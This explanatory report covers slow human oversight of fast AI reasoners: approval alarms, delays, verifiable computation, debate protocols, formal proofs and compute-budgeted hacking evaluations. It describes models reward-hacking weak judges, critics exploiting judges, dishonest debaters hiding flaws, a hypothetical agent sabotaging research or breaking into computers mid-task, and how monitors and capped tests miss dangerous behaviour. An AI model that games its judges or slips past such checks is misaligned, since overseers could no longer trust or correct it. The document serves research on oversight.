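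Asking a person to decide about each alarm can also bring back the problem the monitor was meant to solve. Suppose one command in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor catches 89% of these but flags 1% of the safe ones. At 3,000 commands per hour, the person gets about 30 false alarms per hour and one real alarm about every four hours. With roughly 110 false alarms for each real one, the person may soon start approving flagged commands by habit.

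Claude Code's auto mode avoids some of this by blocking suspicious commands without asking, so the agent has to find another way. A false alarm then delays the agent but doesn't take up anyone's attention. The mode returns to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The drawback is that an agent with a harmful aim gets several attempts before a person hears about it.

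### Enforced delays

A system can also wait a fixed time before a decision takes effect. A bank could hold large transfers for an hour, or a company could keep deleted files for 30 days and give a new program to 1% of its users first. Unlike approval requests, delays require people to act only when they find a problem.

A delay doesn't let people read everything, however. In one hour, 50 agents write 18 million tokens, and one person reads 20,000. The hour is useful only if a monitor, a test or a complaint shows the person where to look.

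The total delay depends on how often agents have to wait. If a ten-hour project includes one irreversible step, holding that step for 30 minutes makes the project 5% longer. Holding each of 600 commands for 30 seconds adds five hours. Slowing a model to reading speed would cause a much longer delay, since a model that writes 100 tokens per second would take 18 times as long to write the same text. Few companies would accept that slowdown while their competitors ran at full speed.

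OpenAI recommends Ultrafast for detecting suspicious transactions and repairing systems during an outage, where a delay could do more harm than a mistake. Companies can still set limits in advance, for example by letting the model freeze a payment but not send one.

### Where slow oversight fails

Slow oversight works only if there is enough time between a bad action and serious harm. An agent that breaks into another company's computers can copy data within seconds, and nobody can make the data secret again. Reading the models' chains of thought after the July attack on Hugging Face may help prevent the next one, but only isolation, strict permissions or an automatic monitor could have stopped that attack in time.

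Holding actions for approval also fails when the text itself does the harm, for example when a chatbot gives bad medical advice to someone who acts on it at once. The company has no later action to hold.

The overseers' own skills may decline too. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts, writes none, and may lose the sense for what a contract leaves out. The article argues that this loss could happen but doesn't measure it. As a remedy, it proposes that overseers do part of the work without AI, just as pilots have to fly regularly without the autopilot. Companies could also hide known mistakes in the work that people review, as Anthropic did in its test, and measure how many they still catch.

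## Can a slow overseer check a fast reasoner without repeating its work?

A slow overseer can check a fast reasoner without repeating its work if the task has an exact mathematical definition. For certain calculations, an overseer can check a billion sequential steps with about a thousand multiplications, and a small program can check a proof that no person has read. When the task depends on human judgement, a second AI system usually has to look for the mistakes, and the guarantees are weaker.

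### Ten squarings and a short proof

A verifiable delay function is a calculation that takes a set number of sequential steps, even on parallel hardware, but whose result anyone can check quickly. The usual choice is iterated squaring, which, as described earlier, small transformers have learned to do. Starting from 2 and squaring ten times modulo *N* = 77 gives 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16.

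Ten squarings raise 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Wesolowski (2019) found a way to check the answer without squaring again:

1. The prover, who did the calculation, announces the answer 16.
2. The verifier picks a random prime, in this case 13.
3. The prover divides 1,024 by 13, which gives 78 with remainder 10, and sends 2⁷⁸ modulo 77 as the proof. This is 36.
4. The verifier works out the remainder 10 independently and checks that 36¹³ × 2¹⁰ equals 16 modulo 77. The two factors leave 71 and 23, and 71 × 23 = 1,633, which leaves 16.

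The check works because 78 × 13 + 10 = 1,024. To check a billion squarings with a 256-bit prime, the verifier needs at most about a thousand multiplications modulo *N*. The prover does the billion squarings and up to two billion more multiplications to produce the proof with the simplest method.

The toy case has no security at all. A real one relies on several assumptions:

- Nobody who might cheat knows the factors of *N*. Since 77 = 7 × 11, anyone can replace the exponent 1,024 by its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4, and 2⁴ = 16. Pietrzak (2019) notes that whoever generates a large *N* can take this shortcut. Wesolowski's method also works in number systems where even the person who sets them up doesn't know the secret.
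- Without the factors, no parallel method is much faster than squaring step by step.
- The prime comes from a huge set, and the prover learns it only after announcing the answer. A prover who knew that the prime would be 13 could choose 5 as the "proof" and announce 5¹³ × 2¹⁰ = 59. This wrong answer would pass.
- The prover can't find roots of a number it chose earlier, when the random prime determines which root it needs.

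In practice, the prime often comes from a hash function, whose output the security analysis treats as random. Boneh, Bünz and Fisch describe an attack on a natural but incorrect implementation of Wesolowski's proof.

### How much work each side must do

Wesolowski's check relies on the simple formula for repeated squaring. Most computations have no such formula, but complexity theory offers more general methods. In the table, *n* is the length of the input.

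| Method | What it can check | Work for the prover or debaters | Work for the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate (NP) | problems whose solutions are quick to check | no limit on finding the certificate | polynomial in *n* |
| Interactive proof (IP = PSPACE) | anything computable with polynomial memory, however long it takes | no limit | polynomial in *n* |
| Delegated computation | circuits of size *S* and depth *d* that a simple procedure can write out | polynomial in *S* | *n* times a polynomial in *d* and log *S* |
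| Doubly-efficient debate | *T* steps, some of which may need human judgement | about *T* log *T* for each debater | about log *T* times the length of one question, with a fixed number of human judgements |

A certificate is evidence that the overseer can check alone. For example, a factor of a 2,048-bit number proves that the number isn't prime, and the overseer can check the factor with a single division.

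In an interactive proof, the verifier asks random questions, and a prover who lies will almost certainly give an inconsistent answer. Shamir proved in 1992 that this method works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory. But the honest prover may need an enormous amount of computation. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum (2017) point out in *Delegating Computation* that the earlier protocols needed more than polynomial time from the prover even on problems in L, the class solvable with logarithmic memory.

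Their own protocol, first published in 2008, needs only a polynomial amount of work from the prover. It encodes the values in each layer of a circuit as a polynomial and works down from the output to the input, turning a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below. Random questions work because two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at no more than ten points, so a verifier that tests one of a million points at random will detect the difference at least 99.999% of the time. A single run of the whole protocol catches a false claim at least half the time, so 20 runs reduce the chance of accepting one to less than one in a million.

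The verifier's work grows with the circuit's depth because the protocol goes through every layer. For problems in NC, which have shallow circuits, verification takes about as long as reading the input. Long sequential reasoning is the worst case for this protocol because the depth is about as large as the total number of steps, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that verifying takes less work than repeating the computation.

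Cryptographic proofs avoid this limit. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, describe a widely used line of such methods that can check any NP statement with very little computation. The guarantee holds only against cheaters with limited computing power.

### When the computation needs a person's opinion

All these methods require a precise description of the computation. A review of a legal contract has no such description, because some of its steps depend on whether a person would find a clause fair. Theorists model the person as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, note that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that consult an oracle. If the conclusion depends on a million opinions all being right, a verifier has to check every one.

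Chen and colleagues show that checking can still be efficient when a conclusion holds even if some of the judgements behind it are wrong. Suppose the result of a contract review stays the same as long as at most 5% of its judgements are wrong. A dishonest prover then has to falsify more than 5% of them to change the result, and a person who checks 60 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one false judgement. The rest of the protocol stops the prover from changing its claims after it learns which ones the person will check.

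### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Debate uses a second AI system to find the mistake. In the original proposal, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), two systems take turns making short statements, and a person decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Training rewards the winner. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and that honesty is therefore the best strategy.

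Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one model has written a large change to a program and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer says that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The author traces the function on that input to show that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to a library.
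4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the production servers run a different version from the one in the documentation.

The judge only has to look up the version number and doesn't need to understand the rest of the change.

Irving and colleagues proved that with perfect play, a debate in front of a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE, whereas a judge alone can check only answers to NP questions. But their theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the task itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In its simplest version, one debater writes out every step, the other names a wrong one, and the judge checks that step.

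Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculate that the judge needs to read no more than log₂ *s* + 3 bits for a circuit of *s* gates. With about a million gates, 20 bits identify the disputed gate, one gives its claimed value and two give its inputs. The bound is the same whether the gates form one long chain or a shallow network.

Once all the intermediate results of a long chain are available, the critic can check them in parallel. A million copies of the critic could check a million steps at the same time, each comparing one result with the results it depends on. Checking can therefore have far less serial depth than the original reasoning.

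This requires intermediate results that the critic can read. A model that reasons in internal vectors would have to write a justification afterwards. The justification may be enough to check the model's answer, but it doesn't show why the model produced that answer.

Human opinions also vary, and handling this can require a very large number of answers. In the version of the protocol for variable judgements, a debater might claim that three quarters of people would find a flaw in a particular study. If the other debater disputes this, the judge asks many people. The number of answers the theorem requires doesn't grow with the length of the computation, provided that small shifts in opinion have only a limited effect on the result. But even in the easiest whole-number case the paper's formula covers, its constants require about 20 million answers to a single question. Such constants are often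 far from the best possible, but this protocol is a proof of principle rather than a practical procedure.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater may be able to build an argument in which both sides know that something is wrong but neither can find it. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the obfuscated arguments problem. They encountered it in 2020 when people debated physics questions in front of human judges.

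Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a large number that quick tests show isn't prime. The dishonest debater claims that it has no factor below some number *X* and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number, and splitting the range further doesn't help. The squaring proof is secure against cheats because factoring is hard, and this false argument is hard to refute for the same reason.

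Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would fool a judge, who could learn that factoring is hard. Their physics examples are more worrying, because an honest argument can also be long and depend on every step. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, one debater says a flaw is unlikely, the other says there is probably one somewhere, and almost every step the judge checks is correct.

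Prover-estimator debate changes the second debater's task. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim whose probability she says is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim. A human judges the last claim.

Suppose Alice makes ten claims, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever claim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is wrong by only ten percentage points. If Alice hides another flaw the same way in the next round, Bob's error shrinks to one percentage point. Alice's reward depends on the size of Bob's errors, so she gains very little.

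The guarantee for honest arguments relies on two assumptions:

- **Alice knows the answers.** An honest prover must be able to answer all the smaller questions into which it divides the problem.
- **The argument is stable.** If each smaller claim has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability *ρε* of changing, where *ρ* is a fairly small number.

Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 studies support it. If 66 do, *ρ* is about 4. If only 50 do, one bad study would change the result, and *ρ* is 50. False arguments lose on average even when they are unstable, but some true ones lose too. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, by a factor that includes 2 to the power 3*q*, where *q* is the number of claims per round. With ten claims per round, that term alone is about a billion.

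*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob either shows that Alice's argument is too sensitive, in which case she loses, or picks one of her claims at random. If Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her but fewer than half do, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so Bob has a better than one in four chance of picking a false one.

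The new protocol protects each question, whereas prover-estimator debate guarantees honesty only on average over many questions. The new protocol can still take a lot of human time. With five levels of such claims, Bob reaches a false claim at the bottom in at least about one run in 1,000, so about 3,100 runs give a 95% chance of catching the lie. Each run ends with a human judgement, and at two minutes per judgement this would take more than 100 hours. Checking every claim would take 9.5 billion judgements. Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do fundamentally better.

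### Debate in experiments

Experiments show that debate can help human judges, but not enough to make them reliable. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a 2025 experiment on claims about COVID-19, debate raised people's accuracy by 6.9%, while advice from a single AI system lowered it by 1.3%.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar scientific topics and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief. People chose the correct one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards, where guessing would give 50%. Weighted voting among several people reached 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall may be due to chance.

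A critic needs to know more than the judge, and the judge has to check the critic's claims. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and abstract puzzles. Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of testing it. Leaving out the rebuttals had no measurable effect, so a single critique provided most of the benefit. These results support AI criticism, but they provide little evidence about the repeated narrowing that the theorems rely on.

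Debate can also make training more robust. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the trained model soon learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Adding a critic raised peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7% and kept accuracy high for much longer.

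But in early runs, the critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing longer and longer objections, and it soon won almost every debate. Limiting objections to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated mistake. A human judge with limited reading time may well need similar protection from a fast critic.

### Proofs that no person has to understand

The computer-checked mathematics of 2026 is the strongest practical case for slow oversight of fast reasoners. The proofs of L = RL = BPL and VP ≠ VNP have versions in Lean, a formal language in which the author writes the theorem, its definitions and every step of the proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules.

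A formal proof is a certificate in the sense of the table above. An AI system may need an enormous search to find one, but the kernel only has to check the steps in the finished proof. The proof's validity doesn't depend on how fast the AI reasoned or how much of its reasoning it left unwritten. A person can rely on the theorem without understanding the proof, as long as the kernel and the axioms are sound.

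Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant, which is known as the specification problem. Lean's conventions can mislead a newcomer. For example, subtraction on the natural numbers never goes below zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Similarly, a sorting program that always returns an empty list satisfies the requirement "the output is in ascending order", because the requirement doesn't include having the same items in the output as in the input.

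For VP ≠ VNP, a reader has to check the definitions of a circuit, its size and the permanent, but not the proof. As a sanity check, Lean can confirm that the formal definition of the permanent gives the correct value, *ad* + *bc*, for a two-by-two matrix with rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*. Such tests can't prove that a definition matches the intended concept, but mathematicians have used most of these concepts for decades and would notice many mistakes.

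Newer concepts carry more risk, as research on debate shows. An early version of the prover-estimator theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers who later became co-authors found and corrected the mistake. Lean would have rejected a proof of the false theorem, but it couldn't have checked whether the corrected definition covers the arguments that matter in practice.

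A formal version of a protocol may also differ from the published one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras checked one of their debate theorems in Lean, but the formal protocol gets its random numbers differently and uses different constants. They advise readers to trust the constants in Lean.

### Judgement, facts and time

For many questions, nobody can write a complete specification. Whether a contract is fair or a medical explanation is clear depends on human judgement, and a debate can only be used to predict what careful people would say. If those people share a bias, consulting more of them repeats the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when the judges are wrong about some of the questions.

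Another limit is that some claims have to be checked against the world. A proof that a bridge can carry 40 tonnes depends on assumptions about the steel, which someone has to test. Debaters can point a judge to a document or a sensor reading, but if nobody has run the trial of a new drug, they can't settle by argument whether it works. The overseer has to wait for the trial, however fast the models reason.

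Even a reliable check doesn't prevent harm that occurs before the check is finished. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) aims to show that an AI research agent won't sabotage its company's work. The argument needs four claims: the agent has become good at debate, success at debate makes it mostly honest, it stays honest in use, and the setting can tolerate some errors. The last claim may hold for a research project in which other people repeat important experiments, but it fails if one action can do irreparable damage.

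An agent can do harm while it works even if its overseer holds back the result until the check is complete, because the check covers only the result. For example, the agent could break into another computer while searching for a proof and still return a correct proof.

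## What does an evaluation at a fixed compute budget show?

An evaluation at a fixed compute budget shows what a model can do with that amount of computation. If the success rate was still rising when the budget ran out, the score is only a lower limit on what the model can do with more. AISI therefore recommends reporting capability as a curve, with a score for each budget.

Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks when it may use 1 million tokens per task, and gains 15 percentage points each time the budget grows tenfold. With *B* million tokens, its success rate in per cent is

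20 + 15 × log₁₀ *B*.

The developer has decided that a model needs extra safeguards before release if it solves 40% of the tasks.

| Tokens per task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% |
| 10 million | 35% |
| 21.5 million | 40% |
| 50 million | 45% |
| 100 million | 50% |

The model scores 35% on a test capped at 10 million tokens, so the developer releases it without the safeguards. With a little more than twice as many tokens, anyone can then get the model above the danger line. The 35% was accurate for 10 million tokens, but the developer treated it as the most the model could do.

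### What should two models get the same amount of?

The choice of budget also affects comparisons between models. Suppose the model above is A, and a second model, B, scores 10% with 1 million tokens but gains 25 points for each tenfold increase. A costs $2 per million tokens and processes 5 million per hour. B costs $10 per million and processes 50 million per hour.

| Each model gets | A's score | B's score |
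|---|---|---|
| 5 million tokens | 30% | 27% |
| 50 million tokens | 45% | 52% |
| $20 | 35% | 18% |
| One hour | 30% | 52% |

A wins two of these comparisons and B wins the other two, although neither model has changed. Testers can hold several quantities equal, and each has its own drawbacks:

- **Tokens** are easy to count, but a token from a large model takes more computation than one from a small model. A cap on all tokens is also much tighter than the same cap on written tokens, since agents read a lot of files and tool output.
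- **Money** matters to most users, but a provider can change its prices overnight.
- **Wall-clock time** matters when someone is waiting, but it depends on the hardware and on how busy it is.
- **Attempts** can differ enormously in size, since one may take a thousand tokens and another 10 million.
- **Sequential steps** are the right quantity for questions about serial depth, but outsiders rarely know how many layers a commercial model has or how often it runs them.

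Published tests use a mixture of these. To put them on one scale, McFadyen and colleagues converted a limit of 3.3 hours on TerminalBench into about 7.3 million tokens, and a limit of 250 turns on SWE-Bench Pro into about 16 million.

They also compared one long attempt with ten attempts that each got a tenth of the tokens. The table gives the share of tasks solved at the largest budget they tested, averaged over six models. The ten attempts count as a success if any of them is right.

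| Benchmark | One long attempt | Ten short attempts | Total tokens at which ten attempts start to do better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50% | 78% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 42% | 61% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 66% | 72% | 5 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67% | 70% | 23 to 30 million |
| FrontierMath | 63% | 65% | 9 to 10 million |

HealthBench is the surprising case. Its curve was almost flat when a single attempt got more tokens, yet splitting the same tokens among ten attempts added 28 points. A flat curve therefore shows only that one way of spending more has stopped helping. (The gain is also partly artificial, because the grader picks the best of the ten answers and a patient couldn't.)

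Older models gained more than newer ones from splitting the budget into ten short attempts. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did slightly worse with the split than with one long attempt. Switching from one attempt to ten can therefore make progress between model generations look smaller.

### Equal tokens, unequal computation

Token budgets become harder to compare when models loop their layers. Over 10 million tokens, an ordinary 60-layer model applies a layer 600 million times. A model that runs the same 60 layers four times per token does so 2.4 billion times, which takes roughly four times the arithmetic, but a results table would list both budgets as 10 million tokens.

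Latent reasoning can make the mismatch much larger. A model that takes nine unwritten steps before each written token runs ten passes for every token a tester can count. With a cap of 1 million written tokens, it could run as many passes as an ordinary model with a cap of 10 million. If the unwritten passes were as useful as written ones, the extra passes would add 15 points in the invented example.

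Counting FLOP instead of tokens corrects for the extra arithmetic, but not for serial depth. Outside testers usually can't count FLOP. They can measure price and time, but prices include profit margins and times depend on the chips. The simplest solution would be for developers to tell testers how much computation an average written token takes, including any loops and unwritten steps.

The problem already exists in a milder form. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra can solve problems with fewer written steps than GPT-5.6 Sol. A tight cap on written tokens would therefore limit Astra less than Sol, whether Astra uses less computation or does more of it without writing.

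### Forty minutes against 75

OpenAI's OSWorld comparison, described earlier, uses time instead of tokens. Astra scored about seven percentage points higher than Sol and took about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol. These times are simulated.

If extra time doesn't lower a model's score, Astra leads at any limit between 40 and 75 minutes. The two points don't show which model is better when a user can wait only ten minutes. OpenAI reports each model's best score across all effort settings, so the results at a lower setting might be quite different.

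The ranking by cost is also unclear. Astra costs $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, but comparing its cost with Sol's would require Sol's prices and the number of tokens each model used. Users can also pay twice the price for Astra's fast mode, which is up to twice as fast. If the model's own processing took up all 40 minutes, a user could get the same score in as little as 20. The same model, writing the same text, would then appear at two points on a chart of score against time.

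### Hacking tests with growing budgets

The best evidence that tests with capped compute miss dangerous abilities comes from cybersecurity. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported experiments with the security company Irregular. Each organisation tested models released before and during November 2025 on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, and both used compaction or a similar method.

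About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points, as in the invented example. Newer models gained more from the larger budgets than older ones. AISI cautions that it had too few attempts to estimate the true success rates precisely.

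McFadyen and colleagues later analysed AISI's data on ten models and 71 "capture the flag" tasks, in which a model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Each model made five attempts per task. The researchers counted a model as still improving if its score rose over the last doubling of the budget at a rate of at least one point per tenfold increase. All ten models met this standard at 50 million tokens.

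They did the same for The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Five models could use up to 100 million tokens, and three were still improving at the end. The other two had levelled off, apparently because Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck early and Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. According to AISI, no model finished the whole attack with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have recorded no completed attacks.

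AISI also calculated how the budget affects a model's 80% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human if the model solves it 80% of the time. For the leading models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14 hours. For one slightly weaker model, it rose from 40 minutes to 4 hours.

Running out of tokens can't be the only reason these models fail. With 20 times the budget, the horizon grew only six- or sevenfold, but if tokens were the only limit, it should have grown 20- to 70-fold according to AISI's power law for tokens and human time.

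The token cap also affects how fast models appear to improve. At 2.5 million tokens, AISI had estimated that horizons on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the doubling time at the low cap were still 4.7 months, it would be about 2.9 months at the high one. The effect looks smaller in the two pairs of horizons above, where the leaders were ahead by a factor of 3 at the low cap and 3.5 at the high one, so the 60% figure may depend a good deal on which models are included in the fit.

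### Low caps, high caps and charts of cost

AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap for some purposes, even though it says the cap understates what models can do. It explained in May that without the cap, the newest models solve almost everything in the test, so it can't measure their horizon. A low cap lets evaluators keep ranking models on tasks that have become too easy. Developers shouldn't rely on the capped result to judge whether a model is dangerous.

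METR handles budgets differently in its time-horizon measurements. It aims to give each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off, so that the result should depend on ability rather than the token cap. This works if the success rate does level off, but in AISI's hacking tests it often didn't, which leaves no natural place to stop. Most of METR's tasks are in software, where McFadyen and colleagues found small gains from larger budgets, so the two organisations' results don't necessarily conflict.

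METR's horizons, like AISI's, measure how long humans take to do the tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, reports that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't publish the agents' exact running times because these vary greatly with the provider and the setup. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

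The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles, plot scores against computing cost. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) reproduces one of their charts, in which OpenAI's o3 uses 10,000 times as much computation as the small o1-mini and the scores show no plateau. But the chart combines several models, so it doesn't show that o1-mini would have kept improving with 10,000 times the budget. The first version of the benchmark can no longer show much about larger budgets, because Astra already scores 98.5% on it and Sol 97.5%.

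### When users spend more than the testers

A single attempt with a large token budget is cheap. In AISI's March experiments, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost $10 on average and never more than $60. Irregular's runs ranged from under $1 to nearly $100. Testers' costs add up because they repeat runs. At $10 per run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks cost $3,550 per model.

An attacker targeting one network could spend the $3,550 budget for all 71 tasks on a single attempt 355 times as long. In the invented example, that would add 38 points if the curve stayed straight that far, which nobody has tested.

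AISI illustrates the danger with a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. How worrying the 5% is depends on how the successes are spread over the tasks. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, an attacker could use the 50 million tokens for 25 separate attempts and succeed 72% of the time. If it always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, 25 short attempts would still solve only 5% of the tasks. The average is 5% in both cases, so testers should publish results for each task.

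Falling prices have the same effect as richer users. Suppose the 10 million tokens in the invented test represent what a typical criminal could afford. If the price per token halves, the same money buys 20 million tokens and the success rate reaches 39.5%. If the price falls to a fifth, it buys 50 million, and the same model that passed the test succeeds about 45% of the time, well above the danger line.

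### Training-compute thresholds

Under some rules, whether a model needs scrutiny depends on how much computation went into training it. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and a US executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 used 10²⁶. Ord argues that heavy use of inference could break this approach, because a model below the threshold might perform like one above it.

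Ord's rule of thumb is that using ten times as much inference compute improves performance as much as using 0.7 orders of magnitude more training compute, or about five times as much. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. The same model would need about 27 times the usual inference to match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

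The 27-fold figure is plausible because the measurements in the section on larger models cover about that range, but the 10,000-fold figure goes far beyond them. Ord names plateaus as the main obstacle, because a model from the time of GPT-4 might be unable to use most of such a budget. But he expected developers to keep raising the plateaus, and the hacking results show that newer models make use of much larger budgets. Few people could afford such a budget for every task, but they may need it for only one dangerous task.

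Ord sees no easy way to include inference in a threshold, because the threshold would then have to identify dangerous uses rather than dangerous models, as the present rules do. He considers adding a lower threshold of perhaps 10²⁴ FLOP for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. Almost every leading model now has such training, so in practice this would lower the threshold for all of them.

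A high training-compute threshold can also miss capable models before anyone uses more compute for inference. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. A 10²⁶ threshold would therefore have missed some of the world's best models. The EU's lower threshold of 10²⁵ may still cover them, since they may have taken more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

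In *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread that began the next day, backslashN (2026) called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, and added that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest ones may have used more. He also thought the consequences depend on how much training the truly dangerous abilities require. His point about the largest models is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem for a threshold meant to catch every frontier model.

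Developers are considering another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects better training methods. But Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It also can't reflect how much inference people will use. Neither measure can replace testing the finished model at several budgets.

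### Curves, forecasts, margins and retests

Reporting a curve of scores against budget takes little more work than reporting only the score at the largest budget. If testers run every attempt to 50 million tokens and record how many tokens each success took, they can read off the score at every smaller budget. McFadyen and colleagues built their curves this way. Such a curve may slightly understate performance at small budgets, because a model told it had only 1 million tokens might work differently from the start. To track progress over time, McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets over a wide range.

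Evaluators also have to decide where to stop raising the budget. AISI is trying to define a "minimum informative budget" by checking when extra tokens no longer let a model solve new tasks. Irregular proposed another guide, the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. As the budget grows, this figure starts high because tiny budgets produce almost no successes, then falls, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that will fail anyway. The budget at the lowest point is sensible for an economical user, but it is too low for a safety limit because an attacker with one valuable target will keep paying beyond it.

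AISI is also developing ways to forecast results at high budgets from runs at lower budgets. In the invented example, a straight line through 20% at 1 million tokens and 35% at 10 million correctly predicts that the model will reach the 40% danger line at 21.5 million. But if the gain beyond 10 million tokens dropped to 5 points per tenfold increase, the model would reach 40% only at 100 million, and if it rose to 20 points, at about 18 million. A forecast is most useful for deciding whether a longer test is worth running. It can't show that a model is safe at untested budgets.

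Chance adds further uncertainty. If the test has 100 independent tasks with one attempt each, a result of 35% is compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 44%, so the model might already be above the danger line at 10 million tokens.

A safety margin can allow for both problems. If the developer tests at 10 million tokens and expects some people to use ten times as many, it should act at 25% instead of 40%, because the larger budget adds 15 points. If it expects some to use 100 times as many, it should act at 10%. It should add a further margin for sampling error. The developer has to measure the slope on the new model, because a slope from an older model will often be too shallow.

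Margins that large would flag some harmless models, so developers may prefer to retest when prices fall or better agent software appears. Retesting works as long as the developer controls access to the model and can add safeguards later, but a developer that has published the parameters can't take them back. Ord argues that open models are less dangerous if they need heavy inference, because users have to pay for it. This protection weakens as prices fall.

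### How much would a real attacker spend?

One objection is that realistic budgets matter more than maximal ones. If an attack costs more with a model than with a human expert, the model adds little danger. Tests at extreme budgets would then waste money and make models look more threatening than they are.

The principle is right, but for hacking it supports much larger budgets than many tests allow. AISI's 50-million-token runs cost $10 each on average, which an expert who charges $100 an hour earns in six minutes. At that rate, the 20-hour attack on the simulated network would cost $2,000. One of the analyses of agent costs discussed earlier capped the budget at 1/32 of the human cost. Even that cap would allow about $62 for this attack, more than the most expensive run in AISI's March experiments.

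A realistic budget also has to grow with the task. Redwood Research points out that some tasks, such as writing a large program, need at least as many tokens as the finished product contains. A single cap that is generous for a ten-minute job is therefore unrealistically low for one that takes a week. Setting the budget as a share of what a person would charge for the task avoids this problem, but it requires good estimates of human working time.

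Testers can consider more than one kind of user. McFadyen and colleagues note that the low end of a curve shows what people with few resources could do, and the high end shows what well-funded groups could do. For medical advice, the low end is probably enough, because patients ask a question once and longer answers hardly improved the scores. For hacking, even 50 million tokens is a small budget if the user is a government, which might spend thousands of dollars on a single attempt at one network.
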